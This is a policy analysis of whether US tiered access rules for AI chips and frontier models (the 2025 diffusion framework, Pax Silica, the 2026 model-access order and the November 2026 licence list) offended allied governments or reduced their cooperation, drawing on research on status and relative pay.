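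Players who had written about losing status used up more soldiers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon found a clearer pattern when he accounted for players' power, which he measured by whether they belonged to the Harvard group, how many people they had managed, and how powerful they felt in daily life. Under the threat of losing status, people with little power wasted more soldiers than average, and those with a lot of power wasted less. Without the threat, power made no detectable difference.

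According to the paper's abstract, this is "strong evidence" that fear of losing status impedes decision making. That seems generous, since the result depends on differences between subgroups in a sample of only 141 people, spread over three conditions. The result did appear with every measure of power, although it was weaker in a simple comparison of the Harvard group with everyone else.

If countries behave like these players, small states should react to a low rank more than large ones. Kathleen Powers raised this possibility in the debate that Levy and colleagues published, and Renshon replied that he had also found a stronger statistical link between status deficits and war for small states than for major powers. That would be a problem for an exporter with many small countries in its middle tier. But a weak country's ministers can still be powerful, and someone who runs a ministry of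 several thousand people may feel secure however few chips the country can buy.

The experiment also threatened participants' own standing at work, not their country's. Renshon assumes that leaders feel a threat to the nation much as they would feel one to themselves, and accepts that his results overstate the effect if they don't. Ward warns that social psychology findings about the status of groups may not apply to the status of nations.

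Leaders who don't personally resent a low tier may still worry about how voters will react. Powers and Renshon (2023) found that the American public punishes presidents for incidents that reduce the country's status. If voters elsewhere do the same, a low tier could give their governments a reason to act offended. The tier would have to make the news first, though, and many voters probably don't know what an export licence is.

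### Telling people how to look up their rank

None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a ranking. A study of university pay does, though it concerns individuals, not states. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put state employees' salaries in an online database. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the database, then surveyed all staff there a few days later. The emails didn't change anyone's pay, only how easily people could find out where they stood.

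The emails raised the share of people who had used the site from about 19% to almost half. At the campus where the survey asked what they had looked up, 87% of new users had checked colleagues in their own department. The main analysis covered 6,411 people and compared those who had received the email with those who had not:

| Pay within the department | Satisfaction with job and pay | "Very likely" to look for a new job |
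|---|---|---|
| Below the median | Down by a tenth of a standard deviation | Up by 4.3 percentage points |
| Above the median | No significant change | No significant change |

A rise of 4.3 percentage points is about a fifth of the usual rate among such staff. It understates the effect on people who looked, because many who received the email never visited the site. Adjusting for this gives an increase of around 15 points among those who visited because of the email, although they may have cared more about relative pay than their colleagues.

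Publication caused dissatisfaction mostly among the lowest-paid quarter of each department. People's rank explained their reactions better than the size of the pay gap did, which suggests that being near the bottom hurts even when the gap is small. Learning that they ranked high did not make people measurably happier.

The results fit resentment better than optimism, although Card and colleagues can't entirely rule out that some low-paid staff were both less satisfied and more hopeful about future pay. A person who learns that colleagues earn more might expect a raise, just as a middle-tier government might see the top tier as something it could reach. To check that the words "pay inequality" in the email had not caused the effect, the researchers sent other staff a similar message that linked only to the salaries of top administrators. It had little effect on low-paid staff.

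The evidence that people acted on their dissatisfaction is weaker. Between 27 and 35 months later, staff in the lowest-paid quarter who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the difference could have been due to chance. A severe recession had made jobs scarce, and news of the website had spread to people who never got the email. The increased interest in looking for another job appeared only among the kinds of staff who were more likely to move anyway. If governments are similar, a low tier should damage cooperation most where a country has another supplier, and may lead only to complaints where it has none.

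### From armed disputes to customs checks

Starting a dispute is a rare and dramatic decision, usually made at the top of a government, while enforcing chip controls is routine work done mostly by officials with little public profile. A slight too small to start a dispute could still make some of those officials slower to return a phone call, in which case studies of war would understate the danger to cooperation. It's also possible that the slight would not affect customs officials.

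Acevedo Ossa's *The Architecture of Recognition* studies which states co-sponsor one another's draft resolutions in the UN General Assembly, which is closer to everyday diplomacy, and also draws on interviews with diplomats in New York. It tests the theory that states grant recognition to others they see as both competent and well-intentioned. The theory is about why governments recognise each other, whereas the worry about AI tiers is about what a government does after someone has ranked it low.

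Renshon's theory suggests that public forms of cooperation are more at risk than quiet ones. He argues that states start disputes to change what others believe about their rank, not because they are frustrated or angry. To change those beliefs, an act has to be public, dramatic and hard to misread. Quietly neglecting export checks would therefore do little for a country's standing, though an angry official might do it anyway. A government that wanted to raise its rank would do better to refuse an agreement in public or launch a national chip programme with great ceremony, and its customs officers could still answer Washington's requests.

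## What happened when the United States put countries into three tiers in 2025?

None of the studies of status looked at export controls, but the US government came close to testing their effect in January 2025, when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Federal Register notice from BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply. A new administration dropped the rule on 13 May, so no exporter ever had to turn away a middle-tier buyer because of the caps. Ministers in several allied countries still protested, and Poland's president said his country felt hurt.

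### What each tier got

The legal text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 partners in the top tier. Ten were EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Buyers there needed no licence, only a signed certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the tier without American permission.

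The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, for which officials would refuse licences by default. The law firm Steptoe counted 25 such destinations in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The remaining countries were in the middle tier.

*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, gave the criteria for the top tier in a single sentence, which described its members as having "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors in line with American security and foreign policy interests. It did not explain why Spain met this description and Portugal didn't.

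For the middle tier, BIS would normally approve licences until a country had received 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate, and would refuse them after that. The White House described this limit as 50,000 advanced chips. That is 15,800 units per chip, about the rating of Nvidia's H100. A chip twice as fast would count double, so a country that bought newer, faster chips would get fewer.

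Several Polish and Portuguese sources described the cap as covering two years, but the rule sets one cumulative total "for the period from 2025 to 2027". The confusion may come from the fact sheet, which gave no period for the country cap but used "over the next two years" for a different limit.

The cap was also less of a ceiling than it sounds, because there were four ways to get more chips:

- A government could have its cap raised to about 100,000 chips by aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with Washington's.
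- Any single buyer could import up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap.
- A company with headquarters in a middle-tier country could apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 chips by 2027. Its government first needed an agreement with the United States.
- Approved companies from the top tier, such as the big American cloud providers, could build data centres in middle-tier countries. They could put up to 7% of their computing power in any one of these countries, and up to 25% in all of them together.

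The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page about the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also had a dashboard for tracking how much of its allowance each country had used.

The caps were meant to keep middle-tier countries slightly behind the AI frontier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes the rule's reasoning that buyers in these countries would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Even the allowances for approved local companies corresponded to clusters about a year, or one generation, behind. A Polish or Indian official could therefore have objected to the aim of keeping their country behind, as well as to the quota itself.

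### Why Washington wanted it

The main argument for the rule was that it would make it harder to divert advanced chips to China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials feared that Chinese institutions were renting these chips remotely through foreign cloud services, or setting up shell companies in countries that could still import them. Three months later, the think tank CNAS (2025) was still warning that smuggling gave China illegal access to advanced chips and eroded the American lead. A worldwide cap limits how many chips can leak through any one country. It also leaves smugglers no obvious place to move their operations, as they could if only a few suspect countries were restricted.

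The rule also gave the United States leverage over security standards. To get its own allowance, a middle-tier company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips and had no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries. It also had to report its chip inventory and current customers twice a year. With these standard terms, other companies could have made concessions like G42's without months of bargaining over each deal.

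A government that signed an agreement got twice the chips, which supporters could describe as a reward for cooperating. Signing did not improve a country's rank, because the legal text put such countries on a separate list with a higher cap, still below the 18. The offer would have been attractive to a government that only wanted chips, but it gave very little to one that wanted recognition as a close ally.

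### Complaints about rank, cost and consultation

Poland complained the most about rank. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said the decision showed that the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a 15 January report by PAP, the Polish state news agency. At Davos later that month, President Andrzej Duda said Poland had been "pushed to second or even third tier", among countries that Washington did not trust very highly, according to Fox Business' *Poland president says Trump's 'comeback' reverses the 'hurt, damage' done by Biden*. The most extreme reaction came from Jarosław Królewski, who runs an AI company. He said the classification "may be the greatest allied betrayal since World War II", according to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing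 Alliance* (2025).

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful" in a post that SpaceDaily reported, and said that allies should expand cooperation on AI instead of restricting each other.

The rule created a different problem for the European Commission by splitting the EU's members. Ten were in the top tier and 17 in the middle. The 17 were the 13 countries that had joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. On the day of the announcement, *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and asked that the whole EU be able to buy chips without limits. Its language is restrained and does not mention loyalty or hurt.

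The Commission also had a practical reason to object. Goods move freely within the EU's single market, but under the certificate a German buyer could not have passed its chips to a Polish one without asking Washington. A Polish company's data centre in Germany would not have qualified for licence-free chips either, because eligibility depended on where a company had its headquarters. Unnamed sources told the Taipei Times (2025) that unequal treatment went against the single market, and one said it would unfairly favour western European companies. Members of the European Parliament raised the same worry, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate on 11 February. The debate was scheduled to end without a resolution.

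Switzerland, which is outside the EU, complained mostly about research. Swissinfo reported that Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, found the decision hard to understand and argued that the United States benefits when Swiss scientists use its chips. Marcel Salathé of EPFL, a federal technology institute, told Swissinfo that the institute was trying to work out how many chips it would need over five years, but could not do so without knowing whether its orders would be filled.

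The Portugal News (2025) contrasted Portugal's place in the "second category" with the exemption for Spain, France and Italy. Portugal also had a clearer material grievance than most countries. According to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory*, the EU was planning a handful of very large AI data centres with more than 100,000 processors each, twice the Portuguese cap. The reason for Portugal's rank also seems to have been clearer. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* named the country's closeness to China as the obstacle.

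Israel, India and Singapore were also in the middle tier, and others argued on their behalf. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, named all three in February when he urged the Trump administration to relax the limits, according to Polish Radio's *Microsoft urges U.S. to ease AI chip export restrictions for Poland* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment singled out India as an important partner with large technological ambitions. Neither statement shows that those governments felt slighted, and Microsoft had a commercial interest because it sells cloud services. If governments compare themselves mainly with their neighbours, all three had less cause for offence than Poland, because no country in the Middle East, South Asia or Southeast Asia ranked above them. Israel, however, might well compare itself with America's closest allies.

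The White House said that the rule followed ten months of engagement with companies, members of Congress, and foreign allies and partners, but Poland's digital affairs ministry told PAP that nobody had ever consulted it. Both statements could be true if the Americans talked to other governments or to a different Polish ministry. Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, said in March that the outgoing administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for Poland's placement, as Erling reported for Reuters.

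### Could Poland have used 50,000 chips?

Poland is the best case for separating the effect of rank from the effect of material loss, because its government and policy analysts published figures. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), a note from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, about 5,000 advanced chips were installed in the country in January 2025, mostly in universities and research centres. Standerski likewise said that Poland was using less than 10% of the new limit of 50,000 chips. Chips imported before 2025 did not count towards the limit, so Poland could still import all 50,000. To reach the limit, it would have had to buy ten times its existing stock in three years.

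It is less clear what Poland planned to buy. Notes from Poland (2025) lists two public commitments, a November 2024 plan to invest 1 billion zloty (€235 million) in AI and a 4.5 billion zloty AI Fund for 2025. If an advanced chip cost €30,000 (an assumption) and Poland spent nothing on buildings, networking or electricity, the November plan would have bought around 8,000 chips and the fund around 35,000. The real numbers would have been much smaller, since the fund was not only for AI and consisted mainly of EU money that was going to be spent anyway.

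After the dispute was over, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that the two-year quota "was five times more than we need" (PAP, *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*). This implies that Poland needed about 10,000 chips.

| Quantity | Advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Installed in Poland in January 2025 | about 5,000 |
| Two-year need implied by Sikorski | about 10,000 |
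| The whole AI Fund, at €30,000 a chip | about 35,000 |
| Poland's cap for 2025 to 2027 | about 50,000 |
| The cap after an agreement with Washington | about 100,000 |
| One EU gigafactory | more than 100,000 |
| Allowance for one approved Polish company by 2027 | about 320,000 |

The licence-free orders would have raised the total further. If ten separate Polish buyers had each used the exemption in full for three years, they could have imported another 51,000 chips, doubling the cap without any agreement. (PISM wondered whether the United States had any way to stop people from setting up fictitious companies to do this.)

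So Poland stood to lose nothing in the short run, and the people complaining knew it. Standerski said the limit would not halt AI development that year or the next. Three Polish technology associations wrote to the US embassy on 27 January to ask for a place in the top tier. The Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) concedes that the limits did not affect any specific project, but calls Poland's placement "a serious blow to the belief of Poles that we are close allies". It mentions Polish soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan and Polish purchases of American weapons. Wolf's theory and the research on small allies would predict this reaction.

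Even so, three material worries were reasonable. The first was about the years after 2027, for which BIS had declined to set allocations. PISM thought that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model but not, in the long run, to let Polish companies build leading ones. Faster chips would also use up the cap sooner. A government that waited until the cap constrained it might be too late to negotiate.

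The American Chamber of Commerce in Poland (AmCham) also worried about investment. Its *Advocacy Bulletin 1/2025* (2025) accepted that the cap exceeded current demand "by a wide margin" but warned that limits on imports might discourage companies from investing. If investors treat a middle tier as a mark against a country, its rank costs it money even when the quota is larger than it needs. Separately, AmCham thought the "negative impression" made by Poland's exclusion could affect its relations with the United States.

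Uncertainty was another complaint. Standerski objected that the tiers were set only until 2027 and that a new administration might change them, which made public procurement hard to plan. Other European countries had the same problem, and Salathé made much the same point in Switzerland.

These worries can explain why Poland objected to a cap it wasn't going to reach, but they explain less well what it asked for. A government worried about supply in 2028 would ask for a larger allocation or a published formula for later years, and it might look closely at the offer to double its cap. Polish ministers and trade associations asked mainly to be treated like France and Germany. This isn't conclusive evidence that they resented the ranking, because the top tier also came with unlimited chips.

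Sikorski's interview comes closest to separating the effect of the ranking from that of the quota. He called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said that the quota was far bigger than Poland needed, but added that "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups". By the foreign minister's account, then, the ranking bothered his government and the quota did not, though "annoyed" is much milder than "betrayal". He also had political reasons to play the matter down. Poland was days away from a presidential election, and the opposition's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, was telling voters that he had persuaded Washington to lift the limits. Dismissing the limits as trivial therefore made Nawrocki's claimed achievement seem less important.

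Duda may also have overstated his hurt, because blaming the outgoing president was a way to court the new one. In the same interview, he praised Donald Trump's arguments about Europe as logical and clear. I think Poland's rank was a real irritant, and probably a larger one in January than the fear of future limits, which gave officials a reason to keep pressing until May.

### "Second-tier status"

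The Department of Commerce announced the rule's rescission two days before exporters had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and undermined relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Officials told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement later. Earlier controls on AI chips stayed in force.

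This statement is weak evidence that the tiers did harm. The US government said that ranking countries was bad for diplomacy four months after it wrote the ranking, but the administration had changed in between. The new administration wanted to drop the rule, so it had reason to list every fault it could find, and the same press release called its predecessor's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The release named no country and gave no example. It also said the rule "would have undermined" relations, which is a prediction about a rule that was being dropped and not a report of harm that had already happened.

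The new administration also had other motives. Chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule. Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) cites an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as something to bargain with in trade negotiations. A fixed list of 18 countries would have got in the way of that, regardless of how other countries felt about it. The administration did not treat the matter as urgent, either. Polish Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reported in January that Trump overturned nearly 100 of his predecessor's executive orders on his first day but left the chip limits in place. His officials later made their own lists that singled out countries.

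A Commission spokesperson welcomed the remark about second-tier status and repeated it almost word for word, according to Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*. This adds little evidence that the ranking caused offence, since a government that has just got what it wanted has no reason to dispute the explanation. Allied ministers' statements in January are better evidence because they came before Washington used the phrase.

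### Did anyone cooperate less?

Between January and May, the offended governments visibly responded by talking to Washington more. Poland's embassy asked for an explanation within two days. A deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the US ambassador, who agreed to consultations. Gawkowski raised it with Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February, and Sikorski with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. By March, Standerski was calling the talks "very constructive" and thought Poland had a good chance of reaching the top tier. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, the Polish embassy publicly thanked it and said it looked forward to a deeper partnership.

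Defence ties seem to have been safe from the start. In March 2025, an American and a Pole writing in Small Wars Journal thought that the rushed announcement had created doubt about the alliance, but they expected Poland to keep buying American arms, hosting American troops and cooperating on defence. This was only a forecast, but it's plausible because Poland borders Russia and Ukraine.

Switzerland expanded its export controls, which are the most relevant measure of cooperation here. It added sensitive technologies to its control list from 1 May to match its main trading partners, according to Baker McKenzie's *Swiss government announces amendment of dual use goods control lists* (2025). Switzerland had already committed to coordinating with those partners, so the chip rule probably had nothing to do with the change. At most, the case shows that being left out of the top tier did not stop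 Switzerland from cooperating.

The best candidate for hedging is Poland's plan to develop a semiconductor industry and increase its "technological sovereignty". The digital affairs ministry announced it on 6 February, as its officials were briefing parliament on the chip limits, according to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). But the plan relied on attracting foreign investors, and Poland had been courting the American chipmaker Intel since well before the rule, with an offer of €1.7 billion in state aid. Some industry experts feared that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese chips instead. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that this was unlikely, because earlier American controls on chipmaking equipment had held back China's industry. The rule did not last long enough to test either prediction.

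Four months is also a short time for a government's cooperation to visibly decline, and much else was happening in those months. In early April, the United States announced tariffs of 31% on Swiss goods. Swissinfo reported that the head of Switzerland's economic affairs office was soon in Washington preparing a visit by the Swiss president. If Swiss officials had become less helpful that spring, nobody could have known whether the chip restrictions or the tariffs were the reason.

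The change of president matters even more. Within a week, the people who had drawn up the list were gone, and offended governments could blame them while asking their successors for better treatment, as Duda did. So even a very resentful government had good reason to be friendly. A ranking from an administration with three years left, still in place after a few rounds of lobbying, would have been a better test of whether resentful governments keep cooperating.

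The rule offered to double a country's cap if its government aligned its export controls with those of the United States, but the country would stay in the same tier. Had the offer lasted, it might have shown more clearly than any other part of the rule whether governments objected to losing chips or to their rank. If they objected to losing chips, countries with large data centre plans should have accepted and the rest should have ignored the offer, whereas an objection to rank might have led some governments to refuse even though they needed the chips. The list of countries that had given such assurances was blank when BIS published the rule, and governments had little reason to join it before the caps took effect.

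## How did governments react to the US lists and cut-offs that followed?

After dropping the three-tier rule, the United States never again ranked every country in one document, but it kept deciding who could have advanced chips and models. It struck deals with individual governments, founded a club, barred all foreigners from two AI models and put five countries on a list of smuggling risks. These actions differed in how far they ranked countries and how much access they took away. The ban on foreigners, for example, took away models that allies were already using, but it didn't rank any ally below another.

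| Episode | Were countries named? | Were allies ranked against each other? | What they lost | What governments said and did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf chip deals, 2025 | Only the buyers | Not openly | Nothing | Accepted American security terms in return for chips |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Yes | Yes, with founders above guests and outsiders | Nothing directly | India, absent at first, joined |
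| Ban on foreign users of two models, June 2026 | No | No | Both models, for about three weeks or longer | Discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 |
| Request about British testing, autumn 2026 | Britain | Only Britain lost access | Early access to new models | Washington reversed the request in October |
| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, since most countries were not listed | Licence-free imports for many buyers | Mostly offered to help with enforcement; Malaysia refused to turn away Chinese investors |

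### Chip deals and a club

In May 2025, the month it dropped the rule, the Trump administration announced large AI data centre projects with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both in the rule's middle tier. In November the Commerce Department allowed one company in each country to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent. Measured by processing speed, as in the old rule, each allowance exceeded the three-year cap for a middle-tier country.

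Deals like these also rank countries, but less visibly. A Polish official could read about the Emirati chips in a newspaper and see that the Emirates had done better, but no official list placed Poland lower. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that the administration prefers bilateral partnerships to multilateral decisions about AI.

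But nobody had a general rule to consult. In May 2025, BIS had promised a replacement for the tiers, but Morrison Foerster notes that its details stayed vague and that exporters were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. BIS formally repealed most of that rule only in November 2026.

The United States returned to a public list in December 2025, when it launched Pax Silica, the State Department's supply-chain group, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Singapore, Israel and the UAE had moved from the middle tier in January to the founding group, while Canada and Taiwan had moved from the top tier to guest status. A country's rank evidently depended on the list's purpose, which gives a disappointed government an explanation to offer its voters.

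India was missing from the launch. The opposition Congress party said India would have benefited from membership, and linked its absence to worsening relations between President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In January 2026 the American ambassador said India would be invited, and it joined on 20 February, during an AI summit in New Delhi.

India therefore responded to exclusion by joining the club, as Larson and Shevchenko would expect of a state that thinks a club is open to it. But India and the United States had announced a trade deal earlier that month, so India may have joined as part of a wider reconciliation. Membership also carries only soft obligations, so joining committed India to little.

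The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, on guarding AI technology, is more specific. Combs counted ten signatories, though other accounts differ. Singapore signed but still appeared on that month's list of diversion risks. A government that joins such agreements partly to show that it can be trusted might reasonably question whether joining helped.

### A ban on every foreigner

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from producing dangerous output. Someone had published a jailbreak on X two days before the order. By several accounts, the order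 was the first export control on particular AI models rather than chips.

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including employees of American companies. Anthropic could not easily separate them from other users of a shared online service, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of "trusted" companies and agencies, all American. The Commerce Department lifted the order four days later. By 1 July anyone in the world could use Fable 5, and Chatham House reported that Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos to foreign partners. So hardly anyone could have felt ranked during the first two weeks, before the 26 June release visibly put Americans above everyone else.

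Unlike Poland in January 2025, allies suffered actual losses. Their businesses and government users lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey analysis. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Access mattered because Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws, and organisations with an earlier version were using it to repair their own systems.

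If anger at access rules came mostly from material loss, the June order should have caused more anger than the 2025 tiers did. The criticism it drew was of a different kind. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is a privilege that the state producing them can withdraw in days, "without regard to alliances". Chatham House objected mainly to the volatility of American policy, which it thought would confuse investors and weaken cooperation on safety.

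Neither complained that another ally had received better treatment, which was the main Polish complaint in January 2025. This fits the idea that ranking adds a separate grievance, since this time no ally had been treated better. But the contrast is only suggestive, because it compares Polish ministers with British researchers, whose job is to think about dependence and who have little reason to talk about loyalty.

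Governments had other reasons not to see the order as directed at them. The Department of War had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court over it. An ally could therefore see the order as part of a domestic American dispute. The order also lasted less than three weeks, so an offended government had little time to respond.

Britain and the US continued joint safety testing, one of the more observable kinds of cooperation. On 23 July, six weeks after the order, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The project was easy to agree on because both governments wanted to know what a Chinese model could do. Still, a British government that wanted to show its displeasure could have delayed the assessment or published alone.

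### "Trusted partners" and British testers

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, while the order was in force. The meeting included attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, under which only certain countries would get the most advanced models. Chatham House expected talk of the scheme to increase fears of a gap in capability and cyber security between countries with access and those without.

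The scheme would have replaced a ban on all foreigners with a ranking of allies. Some governments would have regained access, and the rest would have learned that they were less trusted than their neighbours. Total access would plainly have been greater than under a ban, but resentment could well have been worse, because the countries left out would again have had peers ranked above them.

By early July, the scheme was still only under discussion, and American officials went on choosing companies and allies case by case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went first to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the government's request. The phrase "trusted partners" therefore stayed in use without a published list of the countries it covered, so a government left out might suspect that others were included but could not check.

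Britain did well under this approach at first, as one of the few countries that could evaluate the first Mythos model. Then, in autumn 2026, Washington asked American developers to stop giving the AI Security Institute early access to new models. It reversed the request in October.

This was close to a demotion for Britain, which lost a privilege that few other countries had, despite having done nothing obvious to deserve the loss. It also mattered in practice, because a testing body that sees a model only after release can't warn anyone beforehand. The quick reversal makes the episode a poor test of whether demotion damages cooperation. But it shows that even a very high rank gave an ally little security, which helps explain why governments look for alternatives.

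### Five suspected countries

The rule of 16 November 2026 again named countries, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS issued the rule and also talks to foreign governments about enforcement, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text.

The rule came out just as President Trump set off for Asia (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026). South-East Asian leaders had to answer questions about it at their meeting in Manila that week. The Philippines, which hosted the meeting, was not on the list.

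The other half of the rule, on computing power supplied to Chinese companies, applied everywhere. Morrison Foerster puts the licence threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a small number for a commercial AI data centre. Data centres that already supplied more than that had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

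A Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers therefore faced two problems. One came from Malaysia's place on the list. The other came from a restriction that applied equally to every country, so a similar centre in Norway would have faced it too. Any protest about lost Chinese business is partly a protest about that restriction.

### Offers of help, with limits

Within a day, Singapore offered to help. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in Manila that the government could facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore and wanted to uphold the country's "reputation as a trusted business hub" (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). On the same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology.

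A week later, Singapore and the United States were working on a mechanism for sharing information and letting the United States do its own enforcement, according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* by the journalist Wong (2026). Lawrence Wong also set a limit, saying "We do not enforce America's export controls". Asked whether Washington had given enough help with Singapore's investigation, he said it had supplied some, but not all, of the information his government requested.

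Singapore is fairly close to being a country that ranks low but loses little. Sales recorded there made up 22% of Nvidia's global chip revenue, but users in the country had only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. Most of the chips in those sales go straight elsewhere. Lawrence Wong thought the effect on that trade would be manageable, and was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

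A public accusation that did modest material harm led Singapore to offer more cooperation, which counts against the idea that naming a country makes it less helpful. But Singapore may have taken offence and cooperated anyway, because it had a business reputation to protect.

Malaysia had more to lose, because its data centre industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Three days before the rule came out, banking executives were saying that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The smuggling scandal and the expectation of new controls had therefore done some of the damage before Malaysia was on any list.

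Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the rules. He promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". On 24 November Malaysia urged its data centres to cut ties with seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted, according to *US AI chip blacklist* (Goh 2026).

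Malaysia found enforcement harder than compliance. On 1 December it asked the US for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Johari said his officials lacked proper records of who the customers were (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). He had said earlier that Malaysia had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants, adding, "We cannot simply accuse".

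Malaysia's request for the names seems sincere, because Singapore reported the same lack of information and a customs service can't inspect buyers it doesn't know about. But a government that wanted to delay while appearing to help would also make this request. Washington could find out by handing over the names. If Malaysia then did nothing, the request would look like an excuse.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was more combative than his trade minister. He told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

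Anwar said the American condition was that US companies could export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule differently, as covering advanced chips going into Malaysia and exempting many shipments to American-owned buyers. Anwar mentioned "existing agreements", so he may have meant a separate trade agreement, or he may have simplified a complicated subject for parliament.

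Either way, his defiance carried little risk, because the rule doesn't require Malaysia to turn away Chinese investors. Malaysia could face a harder choice in February, when data centres with large Chinese customers must have licences. Its officials could then help to identify the unlicensed ones or leave the Americans to find them.

Five days later Anwar was still describing the matter as a negotiation. He had told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects of the US chip restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). The reasons he gave were jobs, investment and trade, and so far as he complained, it was about the economic cost.

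Thailand and Indonesia said less. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC her government was prepared for the rule and did not want the country to become a hub for moving American chips to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment, according to Ang. Neither government complained about its rank in these statements, though neither had much time to work out how the rule would affect its country.

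### Brazil and the missing explanation

The reason for listing Brazil was less obvious. The Brazilian Report complained in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) that the rule "lumps Brazil in" with four South-East Asian data centre hubs without explaining why. It guessed that the reason was a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. Lucas (2026) emphasised in his headline, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*, that no other Latin American country was on the list.

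Status theories would predict this comparison with neighbours. A Brazilian reader may well mind that Argentina and Chile can import chips more easily than Brazil can, while the same fact about Norway tells them little. The lack of a specific reason should make the resentment worse, since Brazilians can't check whether the charge is fair.

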